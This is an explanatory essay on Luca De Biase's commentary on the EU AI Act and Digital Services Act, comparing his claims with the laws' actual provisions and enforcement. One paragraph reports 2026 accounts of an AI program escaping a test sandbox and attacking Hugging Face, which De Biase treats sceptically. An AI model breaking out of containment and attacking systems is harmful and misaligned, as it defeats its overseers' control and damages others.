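# Luca De Biase on the EU AI Act and European digital regulation

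## Who Luca De Biase is and which European laws he discusses

Luca De Biase is an Italian journalist who writes about innovation for Il Sole 24 Ore, Italy's main financial newspaper, and has followed the European Union's efforts to regulate the digital economy for more than a decade. Four laws form the background to his arguments: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on personal data; the Digital Services Act (DSA), on online platforms; the Digital Markets Act (DMA), on the market power of the largest platforms; and the AI Act, on artificial intelligence. De Biase broadly supports the European approach. He holds that well-made rules guide innovation and need not slow it, so he disagrees with the common complaint in European business and politics that Brussels regulates technologies other people invent. He is not a lawyer, and in the Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico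 n. 32* (2021), the verbatim record of a hearing on online hate, he tells senators not to expect a legal approach from him because he is in the end "a journalist who studies a lot".

### From Nòva to public commissions

De Biase founded Nòva, the innovation section of Il Sole 24 Ore, in 2005, according to an undated biography from Re-Imagine Europa, a Brussels think tank where he later directed research. He ran the section for years. SISSA's *Luca De Biase*, a later note from a graduate school in Trieste, calls him a columnist at the paper. FBK Magazine's *Those who speak poorly, think poorly and live poorly* (2025), an interview with him from a research foundation in Trento, ends with a biography that describes him simply as an innovation journalist at Il Sole 24 Ore.

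De Biase co-founded the association ItaliaStartup, worked in 2012 on an economic ministry task force for innovative start-ups, and advised the prime minister on Italy's digital agenda in 2013–14. He argues for regulation, but he has spent much of his career promoting new companies and technology. Senator Francesco Verducci, who chaired the 2021 hearing, said that nobody could count De Biase among the sceptics or the Luddites.

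De Biase also belonged to the parliamentary commission that wrote Italy's Declaration of Internet Rights, according to his profile by the Dialoghi di Pistoia, a cultural festival. Laura Boldrini, then president of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, set up the commission in July 2014 with ten members of parliament and thirteen outside experts. The jurist Stefano Rodotà chaired it. One of the experts wrote in a mailing-list message, *Italy's draft Declaration of Internet Rights*, that the commission's task was to survey existing charters and draft an Italian one by the end of the year, to push the Italian government to act. The expert admitted that this had not worked by the time of the message.

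According to Blitz Quotidiano (2015), the commission first met on 28 July 2014, approved a draft of fourteen articles on 8 October, and opened it to public consultation from 27 October until 31 March 2015. Boldrini and Rodotà presented the final text on 28 July 2015. Boldrini said at the presentation that the draft had drawn 14,000 visits and 590 opinions, according to WAN-IFRA, the newspaper publishers' association.

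De Biase was also linked to the consultation through Civici, the platform the Chamber used to run it. Civici belonged to the Ahref Foundation, a research centre on the quality of online information that he had chaired from 2010 until April 2014. Some specialists disliked the choice of platform. In a mailing-list exchange, *"INTERNET BILL OF RIGHTS", AL VIA COMMISSIONE. BOLDRINI*, De Cindio (2014) asked why public bodies kept consulting citizens on proprietary software, and recalled that De Biase himself had asked a year earlier how to make Civici open source. A reply defended the platform on the grounds that the foundation was non-profit, had lent Civici to the government for free, and was working on a licence that would leave citizens' data and opinions open to reuse.

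According to ANSA's *Italy presents bill of Internet rights* (2015), the declaration covers web access, online privacy, the duties of people who share information, net neutrality, and a right to online knowledge and education. The preamble to the Camera dei deputati's *Dichiarazione dei diritti in Internet* (2015) describes the internet as a global resource that has helped make society more open and free. The Italian members also signed a joint declaration with a parallel commission of the French National Assembly. This joint declaration, published by the Camera dei deputati, calls the internet a common good that neither companies nor states may appropriate.

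The Declaration has no legal force. A commentary on the London School of Economics (LSE) blog site called it an exclusively political document, and Rodotà himself said its value was cultural and political. It is modest evidence of De Biase's views, because twenty-three people wrote it and no sentence in it is his alone. It does show that he was using the language of rights several years before the Commission proposed the DSA or the AI Act.

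De Biase's role in the government's working group on online hate brought him closer to policy, but sources differ on his title. ESMH's *Luca De Biase*, a profile from the European Parliament's science-media service, says that he "chairs" the group, while the Senate record calls him its coordinator. The Gruppo di lavoro Odio Online's *Rapporto finale* (2021) lists him alphabetically among twenty-five members and names no chair. "Coordinator" is the safer title because it comes from the formal record of a hearing he attended in that role.

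De Biase told the senators that the previous government had created the group, on the initiative of the justice ministry, the innovation ministry and the prime minister's department for information and publishing. He spoke of a year of discussion. The group's own account is tighter: it worked mostly online, essentially between October 2020 and January 2021, and dated its final report 5 February 2021. (An inner page still carries a notice from 13 December 2020 marking the text as an unapproved draft. The Commission published its DSA proposal two days after that date, and the finished report discusses the proposal at length.)

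The group advised against inventing new speech crimes. Italian criminal law, it argued, already covers threats, defamation, stalking and incitement, online as well as offline. The one gap it thought worth a closer look was doxing, the publication of someone's personal data in order to harm them. It proposed work on three other fronts:

- long-term education, for example an hour a week of digital citizenship in every school;
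- duties of transparency, care and cooperation for platforms, with new powers for the communications regulator;
- public support for new social platforms that do not live on advertising alone.

It partly supported the platforms' position on liability, arguing for a Good Samaritan clause that would let them remove harmful posts in good faith without becoming legally answerable for everything they leave up. It also predicted that Europe would move towards co-regulation, in which the law sets the aims and companies work out how to meet them under public supervision. It warned that governments could misuse rules meant to protect democracy to limit free expression.

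The group, which De Biase coordinated, concluded that the Commission's DSA proposal recognised the principles the group was recommending. It therefore publicly backed the general design of the DSA more than a year before the law passed. His role in the group is firmer evidence of his views than his place on the Declaration's commission, although this text also has many authors.

De Biase's work for Re-Imagine Europa concerned media ecology, the study of media as an environment. The Senate record of December 2021 lists him as director of the organisation's media ecology research network in Brussels, and FBK Magazine referred to the post in the past tense in November 2025. Re-Imagine Europa says the research centre aims to study how communication affects people's behaviour and to propose practical applications. Its description includes no findings, so the post is useful mainly as a guide to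 the vocabulary De Biase uses when discussing regulation.

### The books with Roberto Viola

De Biase has written two books on European digital policy with Roberto Viola, both under the Sole 24 Ore imprint. *Codice del futuro* (2023) goes chapter by chapter through the European declaration on digital rights, which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission signed on 15 December 2022. According to the bookseller's description, *Legge dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2024) explains the principles behind the AI Act, its aims and its likely effects on daily life, and Viola helped to draft the European framework.

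When both books appeared, Viola was Director-General of DG CONNECT, the Commission department for communications networks, content and technology. DG CONNECT prepared the proposals for the AI Act and the DSA, and it shares enforcement of the DMA with the Commission's competition department. It also includes the AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models. The GDPR came from the justice department. De Biase therefore writes about the AI Act as a commentator close to the law's makers. This is relevant when weighing the joint books, but it doesn't establish why he holds his views.

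### The four laws

The GDPR governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. Before it, each member state applied its own version of a directive from 1995, when few Europeans were online. The EU adopted the regulation in April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. Organisations need a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, to handle personal data. People have the right to see, correct, erase and move their data. Independent national authorities can impose fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €20 million if that is higher.

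The DSA addresses illegal content and the power of platforms over what people see. The Commission proposed it on 15 December 2020 to update a 2000 directive on electronic commerce. It entered into force in November 2022, began to apply to the first very large platforms and search engines in August 2023, and has applied in full since 17 February 2024. A hosting service is still not liable for a user's illegal post if it does not know about the post, or removes it promptly once it finds out. The law also adds duties of care and transparency, which increase with the size of the service and vary by its type.

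The Commission proposed the DMA on the same day to address a different problem. A few companies own the app stores, search engines and marketplaces through which other businesses reach their customers, and competition cases against such companies can take many years. Under the DMA, the Commission designates companies as "gatekeepers", mainly by size and reach. Gatekeepers must follow a fixed list of duties and prohibitions, including a ban on ranking their own products above those of rivals, and the Commission does not first have to prove that they abused a dominant position. The DMA entered into force in November 2022 and has applied since May 2023, and the first gatekeepers had to comply by 7 March 2024.

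The AI Act responds to systems whose decisions people cannot easily inspect or challenge. *Legge sull'IA*, the European Commission's Italian guide to the law, gives the example of a hiring decision or an application for a public benefit, where it is hard to tell whether the system put someone at an unfair disadvantage if nobody can find out why it decided as it did. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sets duties according to how dangerous a use is, from banned practices down to uses with no special duties, and has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. Most of the remaining rules were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, with an extra year for high-risk systems built into regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI,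 an amending law of 2026, postponed some of those deadlines.

### Where his views are on record

De Biase's signed newspaper analyses and his blog on the knowledge economy and media ecology are the best evidence of what he thinks, because he is their sole author. They are also short and tied to the news. A column written before a law applies can show what he expected of it, but not how the law worked in practice.

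The books De Biase wrote with Viola have more room for argument, but Viola is a senior official writing about his own department's work. They are a good source for what the makers of the AI Act intended, but a weaker one for an independent judgement of it. Because the books are jointly written, a reader can safely attribute a claim in them to De Biase in particular only where he repeats it under his own name. His solo books, such as *Homo pluralis* (2015), *Eppur s'innova* (2022) and *Apologia del futuro* (2025), don't have this problem, but they cover technology and society in general.

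De Biase is often blunter in interviews and hearings than in print, and less careful about legal detail. For example, he told the Senate that Article 20 of the GDPR gives Europeans the right to download their personal data from every existing platform in a standard format and take it to a competitor. In fact, the article covers only data that the person has provided and that a company processes by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. It requires a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format", but not a single standard.

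De Biase recalled telling Giovanni Buttarelli, the European Data Protection Supervisor until his death in 2019, that such a rule was really more of a suggestion, because nobody could enforce it without a common standard and competing platforms to move to. Buttarelli agreed, according to De Biase, whose account is the only one in the Senate record. De Biase still called the article an excellent idea. He told the senators that the right exists and that somebody now has to build the platforms that would make use of it.

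## What De Biase says about the AI Act's risk-based approach

The Commission presented its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and Il Sole 24 Ore published De Biase's analysis, *Il difficile equilibrio tra innovazione e tutela dei diritti*, the next morning. De Biase (2021) described what the law would ban and what it would bring under control. He got the direction right but made the proposal sound stricter than it was, partly because he never mentioned the levels of risk into which the law sorts uses of AI.

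### How the Act sorts uses of AI

Risk in the Act mostly means risk to people. The Commissione europea's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2024), a question-and-answer sheet from the day the law entered into force, names health, safety and fundamental rights as the main concerns, and adds democracy, the rule of law and the environment. A company's duties therefore depend on what its system is for. Similar image-recognition software can be banned, subject to a long list of duties, or subject to none.

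The Act bans the practices in its highest risk category. The European Commission counts eight, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. An employer who uses cameras and software to judge whether staff look cheerful breaks the law, even if the software is accurate, unless the purpose is medical or safety-related.

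High-risk systems come next, and most of the Act's duties apply to them. Software for ranking job applicants is one example, because hiring is on the law's list of sensitive areas, along with education, credit, border control and the courts. Before a firm sells such software, it must assess and reduce the risks, use good-quality training data, keep logs and technical documentation, give the employer clear instructions, and design the software so that a person can oversee it. The software must also be highly accurate and secure against cyberattacks.

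For most of the listed uses, the firm assesses its own compliance without an outside check beforehand, though national authorities can investigate later. A firm may also argue that its product isn't high-risk because it does only a minor task, such as putting CVs into a uniform format, but it then has to document that judgement and register the system. Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a commentary on a constitutional law site, objected that companies will interpret these exceptions too broadly and that authorities may lack the staff to catch them. It also pointed out that a "preparatory" step can influence the outcome, because people tend to defer to software's output.

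The tier below this carries transparency duties. A company that puts a chatbot on its website must make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. Everything else, such as a spam filter or the AI in a video game, carries minimal risk and no special duties. The Commission says the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU fall into this last category.

At a legal conference near Varese in 2025, Luca Mari, a professor who is not a lawyer, warned that the legal definition of AI risks covering any software, according to VareseNews' *Non serve nascondersi* (2025). A wide definition does less harm in a law that imposes no obligations on most of the systems it covers. A company still has to work out which risk level applies to it, which takes time and incurs legal fees.

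The chapter on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, was not in the 2021 proposal, so De Biase could not have described it.

### Checking the 2021 article

De Biase wrote that Europe would ban social scoring systems like those spreading in China, which track behaviour to rate the trustworthiness of "people and companies". The proposed ban was narrower. It covered only the scoring of people by public authorities or on their behalf, and only where the score led to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. For example, it might have applied to a city that cut someone's housing benefit over unpaid library fines. The final law extends the ban to private organisations, which is closer to what De Biase described, but it still does not cover the scoring of companies.

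He also reported a ban on applications that can manipulate people by exploiting their vulnerabilities. This is broadly right, but he left out the ban's limits. The proposal covered only vulnerabilities due to age or disability, and only manipulation that caused or was likely to cause physical or psychological harm. It would have banned a talking toy that encourages a child to do something dangerous, but not an irritating personalised advert. Legislators later added vulnerabilities due to a person's social or economic situation and changed the test to "significant harm", which can include financial harm.

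De Biase's sentence on supervision needs the most correction. He says the proposal banned the use of AI "without supervision" in sectors where algorithms risk taking direct decisions about people's lives. The proposal put most such systems in the high-risk class, which companies may sell if they meet certain conditions. Human oversight is one of those conditions, so his sentence is defensible in a narrow sense, since a high-risk system that nobody can oversee is illegal. But oversight in the Act means that a competent person can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, not that a person approves each decision. The AI Act lets a bank's software reject a thousand loan applications overnight, provided the bank has someone able to watch it and step in. Article 22 of the GDPR is closer to what De Biase had in mind, because it gives people a right, with exceptions, not to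 be subject to decisions with serious effects that software makes alone.

De Biase wrote that the law would control systems whose databases favour people by gender, ethnicity or where they live. He was right to include residence, because a postcode can stand in for ethnicity in a lending model even if the model has no data on ethnicity. However, the Act's data requirements cover only high-risk systems, so they don't apply to a music recommender, for example. The proposal required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", a standard hardly any real dataset could meet. Legislators softened it in the final text, which requires data that are sufficiently representative and as free of errors and as complete as possible.

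De Biase ended by saying that Europe wasn't even the first with its "ban on facial recognition", but there was no general ban. The proposal restricted police from identifying people at a distance, in real time, in public places, with exceptions for finding victims of crime and missing children, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and tracing suspects in serious crimes. The final Act keeps similar exceptions and normally requires prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. Police who run the same software on recorded footage to identify a shoplifter are using a high-risk system, which is legal under conditions. Neither rule covers unlocking a phone with one's own face.

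These slips are understandable in a newspaper column written overnight about a long legal text, but they all err in the same direction. They obscure the fact that most of the uses that worried De Biase depend on the high-risk regime, which is more fragile than a ban. A ban mostly needs enforcement, while the high-risk regime also needs technical standards, honest self-assessment by companies, and authorities with enough experts to check it.

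### The book with Viola

The subtitle of De Biase's 2024 book with Viola presents the AI Act as a way "to find a meaning in the future of technology". According to the bookseller's description, they explain a European approach centred on excellence and trust, which is meant to strengthen research and industry while guaranteeing safety and fundamental rights, so that citizens and businesses can enjoy the benefits of AI and feel protected.

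The description makes an official argument, and several of its sentences follow the Commission's web page on AI policy almost word for word. This overlap supports the conclusion that the book defends the Act on the Commission's terms. The description gives no reasons for choosing these risk levels over others. The double aim matches De Biase's solo article of 2021, which said that history would judge the rules by both the recovery of Europe's digital industry and the protection of human rights. Critics doubt that the Act serves the first aim. *L’Europa, le regole e la corsa frenata all’innovazione tech* (2026), published in De Biase's own newspaper, Il Sole 24 Ore, describes the law as built around managing risk rather than creating value.

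### Models without a fixed use

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the proposal, and exposed the most serious weakness in sorting AI by use. A large language model has no particular use until someone gives it one. The same model can write a birthday poem, mark an exam or advise a manager on whom to dismiss. Its maker can truthfully say it did not build the model for a high-risk purpose. The duties then fall on the small firm that turns the model into a hiring tool, which often lacks the information and money to find and fix faults in another company's model.

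The German, French and Italian governments nevertheless tried, late in the negotiations, to keep these models out of the law, and sympathised with industry's warning that rules would stifle innovation. A group of AI scientists called for the final text to include rules on large generative models in an open letter, the *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*.

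The legislators continued to classify finished products by use and added separate rules for the models they run on. A hiring tool is therefore still high-risk, whatever model it uses. The model's maker must give technical documentation to the firms that build on it and, on request, to the AI Office. It must also adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Makers of open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

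Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can also designate models. Makers of these models have to test them, reduce risks to society as a whole, protect the models against cyberattack and report serious incidents.

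This reply solves the information problem better than the safety problem. As Verfassungsblog complained, the maker of an ordinary general-purpose model has to describe it but has no duty under this chapter to make it less biased or more reliable. The computing threshold is also a rough guide, because it measures the effort that went into a model and reveals little about how people use it. In the subtitle of *GPAI e AI Act*, De Gregorio, Muto and Sartor (2025) describe the chapter as a mixture of regulatory innovation and weakness in application. Still, most of the companies concerned have gone along with it. In *AI Act*, the introduction to a collection of expert views, Casonato (2025) noted that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the code of practice that spells out the duties, but Meta had not.

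In the FBK Magazine interview, De Biase suggested treating whatever a language model produces as "an additional document, nothing more", to be checked for reliability like any other. He added that AI is not conscious and does not relate to people as humans do. VareseNews reports his view that it is better to work with new technologies than to fight them.

De Biase is harder on the companies in his 2026 blog posts. In July, reports spread that an OpenAI program had escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment, on its own and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *L'uso dell'AI nella guerra alla realtà*, De Biase (2026) called this a "so-called incident" and the latest episode in the "anthropomorphisation of AI", a story with little transparency that was useful mainly to Big Tech. His concern about the storytelling applies whether or not the break-in was real. The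 Act places its duties on the companies that make and use AI, and a story about a program with a will of its own draws attention away from those companies.

By September, De Biase was describing the danger more plainly. In *È pronto*, a post announcing his new book, he wrote that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had asked the American government not to interfere (De Biase, 2026). He argued that by doing so they risked developing very dangerous technologies, above all without limits set by democratic legislation. This is the closest he comes in these posts to arguing for the Act's chapter on general-purpose models.

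He also pays attention to who will enforce the Act. In *L'AI Office si rafforza*, De Biase (2026) went through the profiles for forty jobs advertised by the AI Office. He wasn't surprised that the office wanted lawyers, but the demand for specialists in security, risk evaluation and machine learning suggested to him that the Commission wanted to understand the problems thoroughly and not stop at the letter of the law. He liked the openings for social scientists but found the forecasting posts "a bit too quantitative". The adverts show what the office intends, but its results will take longer to see. Euronews' *Norme Ue sull'IA* (2026) reported in October that the EU's AI rules were facing their first enforcement test, after incidents in laboratories.

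### Two labels for one photograph

Few readers have time to check every document as De Biase recommends, and a label can save them some of that work. Article 50 of the AI Act requires two kinds of label. The maker of a generative system must mark its output in a way that other software can detect. Anyone who uses AI to produce a deep fake (a realistic but false image, recording or video) must disclose that it is artificial, with lighter rules for art and satire. The 2021 proposal already contained a disclosure rule for deep fakes, and the requirement to mark output was added later.

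In November 2025 De Biase described labels for AI-made images as a proposal that had "emerged". The EU had already made such labels a legal requirement, although it did not yet apply. He also suggested that, since these images are multiplying, it would make sense to label human-made content as well, with "a kind of 'organic' brand for information".

Suppose a picture of a flooded railway station spreads online during a storm. If a detector finds an AI mark in the file, that is good evidence that software generated or altered the picture. If it finds none, the reader learns very little, because a screenshot may have removed the mark, or someone may have used a downloaded model with marking switched off. The duty to disclose deep fakes doesn't apply to people acting privately, so someone who makes the picture at home as a prank doesn't have to disclose it. Even a genuine AI mark doesn't prove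 that the station isn't flooded, because someone may have made the picture to illustrate a real flood.

An "organic" mark would have to work differently. Shoppers cannot tell whether a carrot is organic by looking at it, so inspectors check the farm. The nearest equivalent for a photograph is a camera that adds a cryptographic signature to each file, so anyone can confirm that the file came from that camera and that nobody has changed it since. The signature would be useful evidence about the station picture, but it would not rule out a photograph of a screen or a real photograph of last year's flood with a new caption. Text has no equivalent safeguard because anyone can retype a chatbot's draft, so an inspector would have to examine how the writer works.

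A forger would also want to remove the AI label and fake the human one. De Biase's idea becomes more persuasive as synthetic images become more common, because a missing AI label then reassures people less and a reliable sign of human origin is more useful. It is harder to apply to the large amount of work that people and software produce together. Under Article 50, a newspaper need not label an AI-written article on a matter of public interest if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Such an article could hardly claim to be organic, even without an AI label. De Biase did not say in the interview who would award his mark, or how much help from software would disqualify a text.

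## Platform responsibility and access to data under the Digital Services Act

De Biase's "organic" label is part of a broader comparison between information and the natural environment. He developed the comparison in *Lyon. Vivre par(mi) les écrans. The challenge of context*, a talk for a conference on screens in Lyon in April 2022. The talk describes media ecology as the study of relations between people, messages, technologies and contexts, with less attention to any single message. If a post about a vaccine reached two million people and its correction only four thousand, someone using this approach would ask whether the post was false, as a fact-checker would, but also why it spread so much further than the correction and who made money from the difference.

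De Biase wrote that an ecosystem is healthier when it has biodiversity, which for media he calls "infodiversity", and when the relations between species limit the power of each, so that none dominates. Diversity also needs some common ground, or it turns into division. By this standard, a video site with a million channels can still be unhealthy, because one company's software decides which channels most people see. But he gave no way to measure infodiversity, so the idea would not settle, for example, whether Italian media were healthier in 1995, when Rai and Silvio Berlusconi's Fininvest drew most of the television audience.

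De Biase named no law in the Lyon talk and expected change to come through mutation and adaptation, as in evolution. By November 2025, in his interview with FBK Magazine, he was calling the media world "a polluted ecosystem" that needed different rules. The evolutionary image suggests competition rules such as the DMA, which deal with a dominant species, while the pollution image suggests rules that make companies reduce the harm they cause, which is roughly what the DSA does.

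### The argument of November 2025

In the interview, De Biase argues that platforms are responsible for the content they carry, "as the European Digital Services Act rightly establishes", because their recommendation algorithms choose what each user sees, and choosing is editorial work. He says the old defence that users are to blame no longer holds. In his account, freedom from regulation in the Clinton era let these companies grow into oligopolies that now influence the American government. He says they have since helped to undermine democracy, because extreme polarisation persuades many people that all politicians are the same and that they may as well stay at home. He blames the people who built the platforms this way and carried on after discovering the harm.

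De Biase cites no study for any of these claims. The editorial claim needs the least support, since a feed plainly selects and ranks posts, even if nobody at the company has read them. His history is partly right. Bill Clinton signed the 1996 law whose Section 230 still protects American platforms from most claims over what their users post. But Facebook began in 2004, three years after Clinton left office, and the EU adopted its own, narrower protection in 2000 without producing companies of that size. Light regulation may have helped the largest American platforms grow, but it can't be the whole explanation.

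De Biase's claim about democracy is the weakest as he presents it. He mentions a close correlation between using quality information and voting, but people who are interested in politics tend to do both, with or without social media. He also calls 2016 "the Chernobyl of the media", saying that Brexit and the Cambridge Analytica scandal paved the way for Trump. But the scandal, over a political consultancy's use of Facebook data, broke in March 2018, so only the earlier use of the data could have affected the 2016 votes.

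*The Role of the European Union in Protecting Democracy through Legislation*, a legal article on disinformation, cites better evidence from Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled the 2024 presidential election because of disinformation campaigns. The ruling is a court's judgement about one election, and it doesn't show how many votes changed. Outsiders could test whether the companies knew about the harm and carried on, but they would mostly need data and documents the companies hold.

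### How far platforms answer for content

De Biase's statement about the DSA is wrong if he means legal liability for each post. Suppose someone on Facebook falsely accuses a local baker of poisoning customers. Meta, which owns Facebook, is not liable at that point, even if its software shows the post to fifty thousand people. The baker can report the post through a mechanism that Article 16 requires. If the report makes clear that the post is illegal, Meta knows about it and must act quickly or lose its protection from liability. It has no general duty to search for similar posts. An Italian newspaper editor, by contrast, can face prosecution for failing to stop a defamatory article.

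Recommendation alone doesn't remove the protection either. In a 2021 copyright case about YouTube, the Court of Justice held that automatically recommending videos does not by itself give the company knowledge of specific illegal ones. The court was applying older rules that the DSA carries over. The legal article concludes that the DSA "does not revolutionise" platforms' accountability for content.

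His point applies better to the duties of services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, they must assess every year the systemic risks that arise from their design, including their algorithms, and from how people use them. The risks fall into four groups: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and well-being. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks, for example by changing how they recommend posts. The list does not name disinformation, which is often lawful. A platform does not have to delete a false but lawful post about vaccines, but it may have to stop promoting it.

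These companies must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, as Peers explains in his summary of the law, *Digital Services Act* (2026). In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines, so the same duties now apply to a service that generates much of its own content.

A platform is therefore accountable, mainly to the Commission, for how it distributes content. It is unclear whether the baker could sue Meta for breaching the DSA itself, because the courts have not yet settled whether individuals can enforce it.

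De Biase wrote in 2021 that the DSA followed "a logic of co-regulation" on platforms' responsibilities. Each company writes its own risk assessment, chooses its remedies and pays for an independent audit, and the Commission judges the result. A disinformation code that platforms helped write in 2022 has been a benchmark for their compliance since July 2025. In theory, the public can read the assessments and audits, but Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call them legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Their outlet built a search tool that lets people ask an AI assistant about the documents.

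The Commission has begun to reject poor assessments. It fined the Chinese marketplace Temu €200 million after finding that the company had relied on general information about e-commerce instead of examining its own service, including whether its recommendations promoted illegal products. In a preliminary finding, it also called Meta's assessment of under-13s on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary". In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an article for a campaign group that tracks online hate, Sarah K (2026) concludes that platforms can no longer rely on opaque internal judgements.

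Stan (2026) reports in *AliExpress fine* that in July 2026 the Commission fined another marketplace, AliExpress, €550 million over counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products, the largest DSA fine up to then. The Temu case comes closest to De Biase's view that recommendation is central, because the Commission faulted Temu for ignoring what its own software might promote.

### Researchers' access to platform data

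Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from the largest platforms. The first, in force since 2023, covers public data, such as posts and view counts, and researchers apply directly to the company. The second covers data that only the company has, such as the results of tests in which it shows two versions of a feed to different users. The second route opened in October 2025, when the Commission launched an online portal for applications.

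De Biase helped to found the Social Data Science Alliance, a group of researchers that formed in 2025 to coordinate such studies. Knott, Grabowicz and colleagues report in *What scientific research programme does DSA Article 40 enable?* that it had 79 members and 5 supporting organisations. For its first project, the group asked members which questions they most wanted to study and collected well over a hundred. It sorted them by whether they concern how companies train and adjust their algorithms, monitor the effects, or set policies in response. A researcher would look at the last two activities for evidence that executives knew about harm and continued anyway.

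To access non-public data, a researcher must get approval from a national regulator, usually the Irish one, because most large platforms have their European base in Ireland. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, protect the data, and show that the request is necessary and proportionate for studying a systemic risk. If the regulator agrees, it sends the company a formal request on the researcher's behalf.

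One team applied for TikTok data on the portal's first day, and two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. The team received an answer almost four months later, on 19 February 2026. The application had failed five of seven conditions, including security and independence from commercial interests, according to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026).

Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026 and none had obtained access. The Commission official who gave that figure said the process was improving. In September Katrin Weller, a researcher at the German social science institute GESIS, told a conference that regulators had still approved no requests. Bruns (2026) also records in his notes on her talk, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital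 Services Act*, that platforms' catalogues of available data are superficial. This makes the test of necessity harder to pass. Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026) want a broad reading of the access rules in *Seeing in the dark*. A narrow reading does seem self-defeating, because a researcher who has never seen a company's internal data can hardly specify which data are necessary.

Public data are easier to get, but how much easier depends on the company. Bruns reports that X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about the same share. The data researchers receive can also differ from what ordinary users see on the same platform. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) attributes this partly to companies' freedom to decide which formats and accounts to include.

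In the 2025 interview De Biase said the aim was to define a practice for using the law and dealing with platforms "in a predictable and facilitated way". A year later, access to non-public data was neither predictable nor facilitated. Data access under the DSA resembles the right to data portability, which he once described as more of a suggestion, but the Commission has started to enforce researchers' access to public data. Poor access was one of three grounds for its €120 million fine on X in December 2025, the first under the DSA. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve transparency and access, and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

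### The free speech objection

Some Italian lawyers saw the DSA as a threat to free expression from the start. Magnani (2023) titled his paper *Il Digital services act. Addio articolo 21 della Costituzione?* ("Goodbye to Article 21 of the Constitution?"), referring to the article that protects free speech. A company that risks a fine of 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover may remove lawful posts to be safe. The danger is greater with disinformation because the DSA doesn't define it, so companies must largely decide for themselves what counts, under the Commission's supervision. Palumbo and Piemonte (2024), in *Delega di funzioni regolamentari e lotta ai rischi sistemici causati della disinformazione*, examine whether such co-regulation can respect users' freedom of expression.

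The Commission's dual role as political body and enforcer adds to the worry, since other governments can put pressure on it. It also keeps much of its evidence secret. The public first saw the full decision against X in January 2026, when the Republican-led judiciary committee of the US House of Representatives released it, as Fabbri (2026) recounts in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*.

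Defenders reply that the DSA mainly regulates procedure. A platform that removes a post must give the user reasons, and the user can complain to the company and then to an outside dispute body. In November 2026 the Commission accepted Meta's commitments to simplify the reporting of illegal content and make complaints systems easier to find, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). The fines also offer some reassurance, because none of them punished a company for leaving an opinion online. The X decision concerned researchers' access to data, a paid blue checkmark that misled users about who was behind an account, and a poor advertising archive. The Temu and AliExpress cases were about goods.

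De Biase did not address the objection in the interview, although the group on online hate that he coordinated had warned that governments could misuse such rules. He said that journalists should report in proportion, and that giving a tiny minority the same weight as a scientific consensus distorts public perception. That is sound advice for a newsroom, but if the Commission required the same of every feed, Magnani's question would be much harder to dismiss.

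### The advertising business

Critics on the left think the DSA requires too little of platforms. Oleart and Rone (2025), in *Reversing the privatisation of the public sphere*, argue that disinformation is inherent to platforms that make money by collecting data and selling attention, so cooperation between regulators and those companies is part of the problem. They want public alternatives to the current monopolies. De Biase agrees with much of this diagnosis. He complained in the interview that the distinction between advertising and editorial content had disappeared, and his group on online hate wanted public support for networks that do not depend on advertising alone. But he has backed the co-regulation that Oleart and Rone reject.

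The Commission's recent cases bear more directly on how platforms make money. In February 2026 it provisionally found that TikTok had failed to deal with the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, which keep people watching and therefore seeing adverts. TikTok called this an "entirely meritless depiction" of its platform, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. The Commission later made similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram.

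On 3 December 2026 the Commission provisionally found that Meta had not done enough against scam adverts, some of which used AI-made images of public figures to promote fake investments. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that millions of scam adverts had appeared billions of times in the EU, and that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through four annual assessments. The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers' identities and share early warnings with banks. These changes would cost Meta money and probably some customers, but it could still sell personalised advertising.

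A separate EU law on political advertising had a more drastic effect. Google and Meta called it unworkable and stopped carrying political adverts in the EU before most of its rules took effect in October 2025. The withdrawal probably hurts small civil society groups more than established parties, and propaganda that spreads through recommendations costs nothing to place.

De Biase's own remedy is for people to make platforms marginal in their lives and bring more of their relationships back into the physical world. He does not want to shut the platforms down, and he did not explain how the DSA would help people leave them.

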